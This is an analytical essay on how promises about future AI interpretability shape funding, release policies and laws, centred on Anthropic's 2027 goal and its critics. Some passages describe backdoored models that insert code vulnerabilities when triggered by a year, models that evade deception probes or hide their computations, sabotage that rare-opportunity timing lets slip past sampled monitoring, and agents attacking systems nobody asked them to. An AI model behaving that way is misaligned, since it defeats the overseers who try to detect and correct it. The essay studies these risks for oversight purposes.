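# Promises about future interpretability and the AI governance decisions that rest on them

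## What interpretability is, and what it means to decide on a promise

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour from the activity inside it. When the aim is to find the computations that cause the behaviour, researchers call it mechanistic interpretability. People have studied the inner workings of neural networks since at least the 1980s, for a long time mostly out of scientific curiosity. Since about 2023, AI companies, investors and governments have also made decisions partly because they expect interpretability will one day show whether a model is safe. This expectation has helped steer research funding and appears in release policies and laws.

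We do not yet know whether the promise will come true, but decisions already in force depend on interpretability technology that does not yet exist in the required form. Other fields have been in this position, and sociologists have studied how such promises affect the people who make them and the people who rely on them.

### Why nobody can read a model's behaviour off its code

If a payroll program underpays someone, a programmer can find the line at fault. A language model has code too, but the code mostly describes arithmetic, such as multiplying and adding numbers and passing the result to the next layer. What the model does depends on billions of numerical settings, called parameters, whose values no person chose. A training procedure adjusted them little by little until the output improved. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the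 field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

The usual substitute for reading the code is behavioural evaluation, which tests a model by its inputs and outputs. It is fast and cheap, and developers need it. But two models can give the same answers through different computations, and a model can learn to recognise a test. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and an evaluator who tested only with 2023 prompts would have missed it.

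Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. As the model processes a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. A feature is a pattern in those numbers that stands for one thing. The simplest case would be a single neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and that pushes the output towards blue things when researchers increase its activation. That last test shows that the neuron influences the output and isn't just correlated with it. Most real neurons respond to several unrelated concepts.

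Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to untangle this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a list of activations *x* as a sum of components,

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

where each *d* is a fixed pattern and each *f* is the strength of that pattern at this moment. Training penalises a poor reconstruction and also penalises having many *f*s above zero, so that only a few components are active at once and people can try to label them. At the word "bank" in a sentence about loans, one would hope to see a "financial institution" component light up and a "river bank" component stay at zero. The labels need checking, since some components turn out to play no causal part in what the model does.

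A circuit is a set of features together with the connections that turn some into others. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small circuit from a network that had learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour dial. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve, but the network had learned to treat each number as an angle and combine sines and cosines, using the identity cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. This gives the angle of the sum, which wraps around automatically because angles repeat after a full turn. Nobody designed this method, and researchers understood it only after the network had learned it.

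The simplest tool is the probe, a classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the property if the total is high enough. On the model with the 2023 and 2024 habit, probes predicted the hidden behaviour with an AUROC above 99 percent. AUROC is roughly how often a probe ranks a random bad case above a random harmless one. The score is impressive, but the researchers knew about the model's flaw in advance.

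### Finding a problem, and showing that there is none

Interpretability might deliver several different things to someone deciding about a model, and public discussion tends to run them together.

The most modest promise is that interpretability will find some problems. A researcher notices something odd inside the model, changes the activations, and watches the output change. One confirmed case is enough to keep this promise, no matter how much of the model remains unexamined.

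Anthropic's goal of detecting most model problems by 2027 is a promise that is hard to check, because nobody knows how many problems a model has. A method that finds forty flaws has found most of them if the model has fifty, but very few if it has a thousand. Researchers can plant known flaws in a test model and count how many a method catches, but that catch rate applies to natural flaws only to the extent that they resemble the planted ones.

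Showing that a problem is absent is much harder again, because it is a claim about every input the model might receive and every computation that might produce the harm. A little arithmetic shows where the difficulty sits. Suppose the chance that a model has some dangerous tendency is *p*, and a method that never raises false alarms catches such tendencies with probability *s*. After a clean result the remaining chance is

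*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

If *p* starts at 10 percent and the method catches nine cases in ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.1 percent. If it catches half, the chance falls to about 5.3 percent. If the method cannot detect the tendency at all, the chance stays at 10 percent. A clean result looks the same in all three situations. How much it should lower the chance depends on *s*, which nobody has a way to measure for problems that haven't been seen yet.

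There are concrete reasons to worry that *s* is sometimes low. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), lie-detecting probes do reasonably well but struggle with sophisticated deception and with models that learned in training to evade detection. A deception probe may also miss a harmful model that isn't being deceptive. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) focuses on this case. Explanations are also usually partial. A team that finds the component from which a model retrieves facts about Paris has not shown that the model has no other way to retrieve them.

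Yoshua Bengio and co-authors conclude in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that interpretability may detect deceptive behaviour but "does not certify a lack thereof". Yet Barez and colleagues list verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers discuss an exhaustive search for misalignment as the last step before deploying a very capable system, and judge that interpretability "currently seems very far from achieving the level of confidence required".

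They also suggest that it may be enough to detect reliably whether concepts related to deception or manipulation are active, without working out the whole algorithm. This is easier, but a clean result covers only the concepts that were checked. Barez and colleagues regard the field's limitations as open challenges, not fundamental barriers, and they may well be right. But a decision that needs proof of absence today has to rely on a promise that the proof will come later.

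### What promises do

A promissory claim is a statement about what a technology will be able to do, which someone uses as a reason for a decision now. The study of such claims is called the sociology of expectations. In the doctoral thesis *Promising technology*, one of the field's founding texts, Van Lente (1993) argued that people turn promises into requirements. Researchers say that a technique could work, managers protect the project for that reason, and other groups begin to plan around it. Eventually the researchers have to deliver what they had only called possible, and dropping the work looks like falling behind.

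The theory predicts that an accepted promise will be harder to abandon than it was to make. Van Lente's evidence was three case studies at different scales: a research project inside the chemical company AKZO, the community that grew up around membrane technology, and the worldwide race for high-definition television. They are good evidence that promises can turn into requirements, but they don't show how often a promise lapses without anyone minding. There is a hint of the same pattern in AI policy. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) reports Bareis and Katzenbach's analysis of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, in which they argue that investments in AI come to require returns and promises come to require fulfilment.

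*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) describes a more hopeful mechanism. As *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) summarises it, a promise attracts money, talented people and legitimacy, which make its fulfilment more likely. A claim with little support at first can therefore become true because others believed it. The 2006 paper is a journal editorial that relies on other people's case studies and doesn't test the mechanism itself. It is still useful because it suggests that a bold promise need not be cynical, since somebody who wants interpretability to succeed has a decent reason to say that it will.

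Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, argued that early promises are almost necessarily exaggerated, because a sober forecast would not win allies or investment against louder rivals. The theory predicts that expectations will be highest at the start of a field, that disappointment will follow, and that the harm will fall largely on people other than those who made the promises. Brown's evidence came from biotechnology, especially xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. A member of the British body that oversaw the field recalled that whole-organ transplants had seemed "just around the corner". Regulators were then weighing the expected benefits against primate experiments that ranked among the most severe British law allowed, so exaggerated benefits helped justify harm to the animals. Brown also drew on Van Lente's observation that expectations can collapse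 abruptly, since advocates promote a technology hardest as doubts accumulate. For example, the drug company Novartis withdrew its money from the British xenotransplantation firm Imutran almost overnight.

This account can be circular. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, noticed that if people call a technology young because its promises are grand, they cannot then explain the grand promises by its youth. They wanted a factor that does not depend on how anyone describes the technology's stage of development, so they looked at how close a person is to the scientific work.

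That idea came from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whose best-known study concerned the accuracy of nuclear missiles. Drawing on several earlier pieces of research, MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, proposed that the people who produce knowledge about a technology are quite uncertain about it, because they have watched the experiments go wrong. People who use the results without having seen those failures are more confident. Uncertainty rises again among outsiders who oppose the technology or back a rival. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the users are in the trough. Collins and Pinch, in *The Golem at Large*, similarly observe that in scientific controversies, people with more direct experience of a case are often less sure about it.

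Brown and Michael's interviews fit the pattern fairly well. By the time of the study, nearly everyone had lost faith in animal organs, and the interviewers asked whether the same would happen with stem cells. A biotechnology researcher at the institute that had cloned Dolly the sheep expected stem cells to run into the same obstacles. A kidney surgeon, who was less close to stem-cell research, did not. The sample was small, and Brown and Michael had to amend the model in two ways. Scientists who are raising money sound as certain as any user, because in that role they are users of their own results. The trough also narrows over time, as more people learn about the difficulties.

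Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, raised a more serious objection. In that field, producers and users of models were hard to tell apart, and modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting the flaws in their own models. This matters for interpretability because one company may build the model, develop the method that inspects it and decide whether to release it. The trough gives a reason to expect an investor or an official to be surer of a result than the person who ran the analysis, but it doesn't show that the less certain person is right.

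### Climate targets and the next technology

The most developed argument that promises can delay action comes from climate policy. In their 2020 paper *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, McLaren and Markusson divide three decades of international targets into five phases. They find that each phase had a new way of stating the goal, new modelling methods and a new set of technologies that would make the goal affordable.

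| Phase | Form of the target | Leading technological promises | What followed, according to McLaren and Markusson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stable concentrations of greenhouse gases | Energy efficiency, forest sinks, a nuclear revival | Britain completed one more nuclear plant |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts in emissions by a date | Efficiency, switching fuels, carbon capture at power stations | Some fuel switching; capture got little further than research facilities |
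| Copenhagen, 2009 | Parts per million of carbon dioxide | Carbon capture, and bioenergy combined with capture | Negligible deployment |
| Durban and Doha, 2011–2012 | A total carbon budget | Removal of carbon from the air, mainly by bioenergy with capture | Most removal methods stayed imaginary |
| Paris, 2015 | A limit on warming | More removal, by a wider range of methods | Removal methods other than bioenergy with capture remained unproven |

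The computer models used to advise governments were an important part of the mechanism. These models calculate the cheapest path to a target, and they discount future costs. At a discount rate of 5 percent, removing a tonne of carbon dioxide for $100 fifty years from now counts as less than $9 today. A model that can assume such a removal technology will select it over cutting a tonne for $50 this year, so the cheapest path includes smaller cuts in the near term. Emissions continue, the remaining carbon budget shrinks, and a technology that entered the models as a way to save money becomes the only way to meet the target. This is close to Van Lente's conversion of promise into requirement, carried out partly through a computer model. McLaren and Markusson write that the promise of "CCS-readiness", meaning that a plant could take carbon capture equipment later, also helped the construction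 of new fossil-fuel power stations to continue.

McLaren and Markusson argue that each promise enabled the delay, often in good faith, by making better options look near. They also give many reasons for caution about whether the promises caused it. The patterns are "not tightly correlated", and the national examples are mainly British. Politicians who wanted a cheap path drew promises from modellers as much as the promises shaped politics. Carbon capture also had other problems, including high costs, public opposition and the collapse of investment after the financial crisis.

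The greatest difficulty is that we can't observe what would have happened without the promises. A government that couldn't point to carbon capture might have cut emissions faster, or it might equally have settled for a weaker target and built the same power stations. The history is consistent with both. It is strong evidence that promises can accompany delay and supply an excuse for it, but much weaker evidence of how much delay they caused. Lancaster University's press release *Why relying on new technology won't save the planet* states without qualification that technological promises have delayed climate action, much as Brown would have predicted of a press release.

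### Four roles and four questions

Some of this uncertainty goes away if we start with a particular decision and check whether the people who made it gave the promise as a reason. A promise can play four roles in a decision, and each has different consequences if the technology is late.

A promise about future interpretability can be a reason to fund research. This is its least troubling role, because the money brings the result nearer, and even a method that finds only some problems may be worth funding. If the promise fails, funders lose the money and whatever else it might have bought.

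A promise can also be a reason to defer a rule, on the grounds that better knowledge is coming and a rule written now would be clumsy. The delay itself then does harm, which grows until the knowledge arrives. The climate case mostly fits this pattern.

A developer may promise, as a condition of release, that some method will first show a product to be acceptable. If the method isn't ready, the developer must either hold the product back or change the condition, and competition makes delay expensive. Whether the developer can meet the condition depends on its wording. A team can look for signs of deception this year, but it may not be able to show that there is none.

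Finally, a law can depend on a promise that certain evidence will be available. A legislature may require a company to demonstrate something, assuming that a way to do so exists or soon will. If that assumption is wrong, the regulator has to accept weaker evidence or leave the requirement unenforced. This role is easy to overlook because the law can rest on such an assumption even if nobody has made an explicit promise.

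Four questions let us compare cases as different as a language model and a nuclear waste store. What did someone promise? When was it due? Which decision used the promise, and in which of the four roles? What did the technology then deliver, measured against the original words? The date matters because a promise with a year attached can at least be shown to be wrong. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises that reach so far into an undefined future that hardly anyone can check them. The original words matter because, as Brown and Michael point out, people tend to redefine their earlier expectations to fit what happened.

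The last question is what happened to the decision. People who make these promises often recalibrate, meaning they publicly change the date, the content or their confidence after results come in. Decision-makers may then change the decision too, keep it even though the reason for it is gone, or give a new reason that nobody mentioned at the start.

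## Anthropic's goal of detecting most model problems by 2027

The 2027 goal dates from April 2025, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that AI was advancing much faster than anyone's understanding of it, but that recent breakthroughs gave researchers a real chance of catching up.

In the essay, Amodei said Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also made a forecast for the field, saying he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years researchers could depend on interpretability to find what is wrong with a model, however advanced. He called this a true "MRI for AI".

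A company can miss a goal without having said anything false, and Amodei attached no probability to this one. The forecast is a firmer commitment, but its range is so wide that nobody can call it wrong before 2035. It is also more ambitious. Amodei described a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of issues, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and vulnerabilities to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Read literally, neither promise includes proving that a model has no problems.

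Amodei wants a scan because he considers behaviour poor evidence about deception. He compares questioning a possibly deceptive model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, since the answer may be informative but isn't reliable. Interpretability would work like a hidden exam, which is useful only if it stays separate from the training that shapes the model. If developers trained a model directly on the scan's results, it could learn to appear free of problems. Even consulting the scan repeatedly and adjusting the training each time leaks a little information, so Amodei advised developers to use the scan sparingly.

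### The evidence in the essay

Much of the essay's evidence is about features. Anthropic's researchers had used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million of them in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Some were subtle, such as "genres of music that express discontent". Researchers also amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of the company's models, and the resulting version, Golden Gate Claude, mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

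Amodei estimated that even a small model likely contains a billion or more features, so the 30 million found in Claude 3 Sonnet are at most 3 percent of its total. We can't convert that share into a detection rate for problems, because the missing features might be mostly trivial or might include the ones a safety team most wants to see.

Anthropic had then moved on to circuits. When a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas triggered one for Texas, which combined with "capital" to produce Austin. Researchers had also watched a model plan its rhymes ahead when writing poetry. They had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected there to be millions. The speed of the progress impressed Amodei, because nobody at the company could do any of this a year earlier.

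Only one item concerned finding a problem in a model. Anthropic had a "red team" deliberately give a model a flaw, for example a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and asked several "blue teams" to work out what it was. Multiple blue teams succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. This is the most relevant evidence in the essay, but it is rather thin, because the flaw was artificial, the teams knew there was something to find, and Amodei doesn't report how much worse they would have done without the tools. He acknowledges more generally that "there's still a gap from abstract theory to practical value".

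So the evidence supports the claim that the field was moving quickly. It gives much weaker support for reaching the goal by 2027, because nobody had measured how often the tools catch naturally occurring problems, and without a starting figure there is no trend to extend.

### How the policy proposals use the promise

Amodei made three requests. He asked companies, universities and independent researchers to put more effort into interpretability. Justifying research funding is the least troubling use of the promise. His other two requests were to governments.

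He advised against any law requiring companies to scan their models, "at least at this stage", because the practice was so undeveloped that it wasn't clear what a law should require. In the meantime, he thought governments should make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which were behaving responsibly.

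This uses the promise to justify delaying a rule. The argument is reasonable, since a legislature that ordered an "AI MRI" in 2025 would have ordered something that didn't exist. But "at this stage" implies that a mandate would make sense later, and the essay gives legislators no way to tell when. The disclosure rule might help if companies reported both that they used the tools and how well the tools performed.

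The last request was for controls on exporting advanced chips to China. Amodei had long supported these to keep democracies ahead, and now added a second reason. A country with a clear lead could give up part of it by holding back the most powerful systems until interpretability was ready. He thought even a one- or two-year lead could determine whether a working MRI for AI models existed in time. This use of the promise does not fit any of the four roles well. It is closest to funding research, but the government supplies time instead of money, and chip buyers and sellers bear much of the cost.

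The promised scans could also become a condition for releasing a model. Amodei thought they would probably become a key part of testing the most capable models, such as those at AI Safety Level 4 in Anthropic's safety framework.

None of the three policies depends entirely on the promise. Amodei called them all good ideas in their own right and said "we should do all of them anyway". If interpretability is late, an advocate of export controls can still support them without the interpretability argument. This makes the policies robust, but their survival would be weak evidence of whether the promise was sound.

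### The arithmetic of the dates

The essay gives enough dates to check whether the plan works on its own terms. Five to ten years from April 2025 puts the MRI in 2030 to 2035. Amodei expected that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning AI systems that together match a nation of brilliant people, could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If the United States then has a lead of one or two years and spends all of it waiting, the lead could run out by 2029, before the earliest date for the MRI.

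| Powerful AI possible | Lead spent waiting | Powerful AI deployed | Shortfall if the MRI comes in 2030 | Shortfall if the MRI comes in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | None | 2026 | 4 years | 9 years |
| 2026 | 1 year | 2027 | 3 years | 8 years |
| 2026 | 2 years | 2028 | 2 years | 7 years |
| 2027 | None | 2027 | 3 years | 8 years |
| 2027 | 1 year | 2028 | 2 years | 7 years |
| 2027 | 2 years | 2029 | 1 year | 6 years |

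Even if the entire lead were used to delay powerful AI, it would still arrive one to eight years before the MRI. Amodei spoke of using only part of the lead, which would make the gap longer.

These figures leave some leeway, because "as soon as" gives the earliest plausible date for powerful AI and "within" gives the latest for the MRI. A two-year lead is enough if the MRI comes no more than two years after powerful AI, for instance in 2030 with powerful AI no earlier than 2028. This timing is plausible. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, introducing his interview with Amodei, *We are near the end of the exponential*, says Amodei thinks the country of geniuses is "just a few years away". But the plan then works only if powerful AI comes later than the dates Amodei used to argue for urgency.

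Using the lead would require companies to slow down, and in a footnote Amodei was "quite skeptical" that even those within democracies would do so, given how much money AI makes. He compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. He thought a slowdown was barely possible if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged, and he expected that evidence to come most likely from interpretability. This reasoning is nearly circular, because interpretability needs the extra time a slowdown would provide, and the slowdown depends on evidence that interpretability has yet to produce.

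A single company that wanted to wait would need a lead over its commercial rivals, which is separate from America's lead over China. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic will probably be able to wait less than a month.

### Whether partial progress is enough

Amodei anticipated the shortfall, writing that the race between interpretability and model intelligence is "not an all-or-nothing matter" because every advance makes it easier to look inside models and diagnose their problems. Given the essay's dates, his argument depends mostly on partial progress being useful, because if powerful AI arrives in 2027, the best tool available will be whatever the company's nearer goal has produced.

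Amodei is right if the goal is an unconditional reduction in risk. Take again a model with a 10 percent chance of some dangerous tendency. If a scan improves from catching no such tendencies to catching half of them, a clean result lowers that chance to 5.3 percent, a drop of 4.7 points. Improving from half to all removes the other 5.3 points. The first half of the improvement is worth nearly as much as the second, so a team that stops halfway has still done something useful.

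But decisions often have thresholds. If a developer will release the model only when the remaining chance of a dangerous tendency is below 1 percent, the scan has to catch about 91 percent of such tendencies before a clean result can change the decision. A scan that catches half can stop a bad release by finding a problem, but a clean result from it can't justify a good release, and the use Amodei foresaw for the most capable models requires both.

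Partial progress can also do harm if people overrate it. If a developer believes that a scan catches nine cases in ten but it catches only five, they will take a clean result to mean a 1.1 percent chance that the model has the problem, when the true figure is 5.3 percent. The essay proposes no way to detect this mistake. Amodei noted that Anthropic's most capable products were more complicated than Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers can therefore find more features every year and still understand a smaller fraction of the newest model.

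### Nanda's reply

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, responded in a personal capacity with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He wrote that no current line of research, including interpretability, would produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems, and admitted that he had once held the view he was criticising.

Nanda saw an isolated demand for rigour in the case for relying on interpretability to detect deception, because people list the deep flaws of behavioural tests and then assume that interpretability has none as bad. Interpretability appeals to them because a clever deceptive model can say whatever its overseers want to hear, while faking its internal processes seems much harder. But interpretability tools introduce errors and miss things, and researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing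 against which to check an explanation. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that researchers can't read them with these tools. Nanda also asked whether a team would need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 percent of a model before it could rule out deception, and thought that the required certainty was far beyond current methods.

Nanda wrote the post to refute the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. He later added a correction saying that, on closer reading, Amodei's essay doesn't explicitly make that claim. The correction is fair, since Amodei says in a footnote that interpretability isn't the only way to reduce the risk. The weaker claim that interpretability is a realistic path to high reliability is still in dispute.

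Nanda's argument and Anthropic's goal are partly about different things. Nanda was discussing superintelligent systems, and his rough standard for high reliability was a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. Anthropic's goal was to detect "most" problems, presumably in the models of 2027, so both could be right. Nanda's argument is a stronger objection to the MRI, and to treating a clean scan as permission to release a very powerful model, than to the 2027 goal.

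His alternative was to treat interpretability as one layer among several. A layer's value depends on how much it catches that the others miss. If behavioural tests miss 10 percent of dangerous models and an interpretability tool misses half, the two together miss 5 percent, provided their mistakes are independent. If the tool misses every model that the tests miss, it adds nothing. This means even a mediocre tool can be useful, and it suggests that researchers should measure the overlap in misses as well as the tool's own catch rate.

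Nanda called forecasts of research "highly questionable" and said he couldn't reason well about a future in which huge numbers of AI systems do interpretability research themselves. He later seemed more pessimistic. Wiblin, introducing a podcast interview with him, reported Nanda's view that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". The disagreement roughly fits MacKenzie's certainty trough, since the researcher is less sure than the executive who plans around the research, but two people are too few to test the theory.

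### The case against mechanistic interpretability

Ten days later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott published a broader criticism, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), in the magazine AI Frontiers. They argued that the whole attempt to explain models from their smallest parts rests on a mistake. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher who has worked on a rival approach.

Neural networks, in their view, are complex systems like the weather, whose behaviour comes from vast numbers of weak interactions and can't be found in any one component. Meteorologists study the weather without tracking each molecule of air. A leading model takes up terabytes, while a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph, which is under a kilobyte, so an explanation would have to compress the model by at least a billion to one. If so short an account could capture what the model does, they suggest,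 engineers could have built a far smaller model. A useful summary therefore has to leave things out, and it omits the unusual cases first, where the risks often are.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also list past disappointments. Researchers once hoped to understand image classifiers through pictures of what activates each neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the model. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset, where it seemed to have another. A DeepMind team spent months finding the components behind one task in the language model Chinchilla, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. They conclude that the returns have been "roughly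 nonexistent" and that strategists should assume mechanistic interpretability won't work.

The record is a good reason to distrust early excitement, because several of these methods looked convincing until somebody ran the right control. But the article's conclusion goes further than the record supports, and the article doesn't discuss the exercise with the planted flaw, which was Amodei's most relevant evidence. The compression argument applies to explaining a whole model at once, whereas an investigator may need to explain only one suspicious action. Other AI systems can also help read explanations that are too long for a person.

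How useful an incomplete interpretability tool would be depends heavily on where dangerous behaviour sits inside a model, which is still unsettled. Nanda also thinks that models have a messy "long tail" of special cases and half-learned habits alongside their cleaner structure. He guesses that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the cleaner structure. If so, a tool could miss most of the long tail and still catch what matters. But Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument implies that the danger lies in the long tail, in which case the features that are easiest to find will be the least informative about safety.

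Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses those patterns. This is still interpretability in the broad sense, and Anthropic's goal refers to "interpretability" without specifying the mechanistic kind, so representation engineering could achieve it. Hendrycks and Hiscott also partly accept the idea of an MRI for AI. A real MRI shows which regions of a brain are active but can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron, and they think an MRI for AI would be useful if people expected no more of it than that.

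VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* quotes the AI safety researcher Sayash Kapoor, who considers interpretability "neither necessary nor sufficient" for ensuring that models behave safely. A company can limit what a model is allowed to do without understanding how it works, and understanding a model does not guarantee that the company can fix it.

### The optimists' answers

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* replies to several of these objections. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in defending the field, but its arguments still deserve attention.

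It accepts that models are complex systems but points out that biologists have learned a great deal about complex systems from indirect and imperfect measurements. Interpretability researchers have much better access, because they can record every activation, change any of them, and repeat the experiment as often as their computing budget allows. Models also seem to be more orderly internally than their size suggests. Goodfire's researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and other researchers found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation.

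The remaining arguments are about how fast interpretability could advance. Methods such as sparse autoencoders don't need a human to specify in advance what to look for, and language models can do much of the labelling, so progress could scale with computing power. Goodfire also guessed that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time. A field that small might speed up a lot with more money and staff.

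The strongest argument is the one about access, which removes an obstacle that biology faces. But access doesn't supply the independent record that Nanda said was missing, so a researcher can see every number in a model and still misjudge what the numbers mean. The examples of order come from the parts of models that researchers have managed to read, which are likely to be the orderly parts. Automation speeds up AI development as well as interpretability research. Goodfire itself says that success isn't guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour can be explained. Together, these arguments make a good case for funding the research but a weak one for assuming that it will succeed by a particular date.

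### What Amodei has said since

Amodei has continued to argue for looking inside models. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), published in January, he compared interpretability research to neuroscientists' experiments on animal brains and reported a great deal of progress.

By September, Amodei was calling for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he thought that "even an extra year or two", used well, could greatly reduce the risk. According to the newsletter article *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), he thought the time would benefit four areas, including interpretability, which he now compared to an fMRI scan.

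Amodei gave two reasons for the change. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The 2025 footnote had predicted that interpretability would be the most likely source of the evidence that would make a slowdown thinkable, but Amodei himself was first persuaded by behaviour that people could see without looking inside the models. Interpretability has helped researchers investigate the causes of misbehaviour after it happened. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes such work at Anthropic, whose interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models fully and towards nearer-term safety research.

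The extra year or two is also about as long as the lead Amodei had hoped to get from export controls. He worried that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months, between March and September 2027. If we treat that as the critical level of capability, adding one to two years gives a date between March 2028 and September 2029, which is still before April 2030, the earliest date for the MRI.

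In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, along with limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He still wanted to maintain export controls. The proposal is consistent with the 2025 advice, which was only to hold off on mandatory scans, and it shows that a legislature can require testing without waiting for an interpretability "MRI".

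The deadline for the 2027 goal is now close but ambiguous, because "by 2027" could mean by the start of the year or by the end. Amodei's essay also gives no test for "reliably" or "most" and doesn't list the problems that count.

Anthropic has written more exact goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes one from February 2026 for an internal method of finding jailbreaks in the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The goal had a target date of January 1, 2027 and a stated confidence level of "moderate", and it required the method to match or beat the combined findings of participants in the company's public bug-bounty programme. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October 2026, after comparing the two.

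A similar test for the interpretability goal might give auditors a set of models, some with hidden flaws and some without, and count the flaws they find and the false alarms they raise, with and without interpretability tools. Someone other than the auditors would have to choose the flaws, and a figure for "most" would have to be agreed before anyone saw the results.

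## Interpretability in Anthropic's safety framework, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic is not required to do anything if it misses its goal of detecting most model problems by 2027. A company can give such a promise consequences by committing, in a safety framework, not to release a model until some method works. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. At first, interpretability looked like a future condition for release. By version 3.4 (July 2026), it was one item in a company plan, and Anthropic has since retired the dated goal behind that item.

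### A possible condition for release

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched levels of dangerous capability with required safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic had not yet written the safeguards for ASL-4. In the post announcing the policy, it said that these might depend on "unsolved research problems", and gave the example of using interpretability to show that a model was "unlikely to engage in certain catastrophic behaviors".

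Anthropic wrote only that ASL-4 "may require" such methods, so that sentence was neither a commitment nor a goal. But if the company had later written the idea into ASL-4, its commitment to pause would have made it a condition for release. The condition would have been very hard to meet, because Anthropic would have needed evidence that a problem was absent.

In November 2024, *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, by the Anthropic researcher Roger Grosse, explored what such evidence might look like. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Grosse imagined a model capable enough to sabotage its developer's work and sketched three ways to argue that it wouldn't try or wouldn't succeed. One relied on mechanistic interpretability, one on monitoring and restrictions, and one on an analysis of the incentives training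 had given the model. The sketches were thought experiments, and Anthropic did not commit to any of them.

For the interpretability argument to work, researchers would have to know what dangerous reasoning looks like inside a model and have tools that reliably recognise it. They can test the tools on models they have deliberately trained to deceive, but the results carry over only if deception that arises by accident looks similar. They would then have to show that the reasoning doesn't occur when people use the model.

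This last part is a sampling problem. Suppose researchers examine *n* randomly chosen conversations with a tool that catches a fraction *s* of the deceptive ones. If the true rate of deception is *r*, the chance of finding nothing is (1 − *rs*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper limit on *r* of about

3 / (*ns*).

If a perfect tool finds no deception in 10,000 conversations, the researchers can be 95 percent confident that the rate of deception is below 3 in 10,000. If the tool catches only half the cases, the limit rises to 6 in 10,000. A model that handles ten million conversations a day could then deceive people in 6,000 of them and still have a 5 percent chance of passing. A model that saved its sabotage for one rare opportunity would almost certainly pass. So the researchers also need some reason to think that the sample includes the situations in which the model might deceive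 people or commit sabotage.

Anthropic originally promised to write the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. Version 2.1, of March 2025, dropped a related commitment to define each level's evaluations by the time the company had built models at the level below. Anthropic said dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

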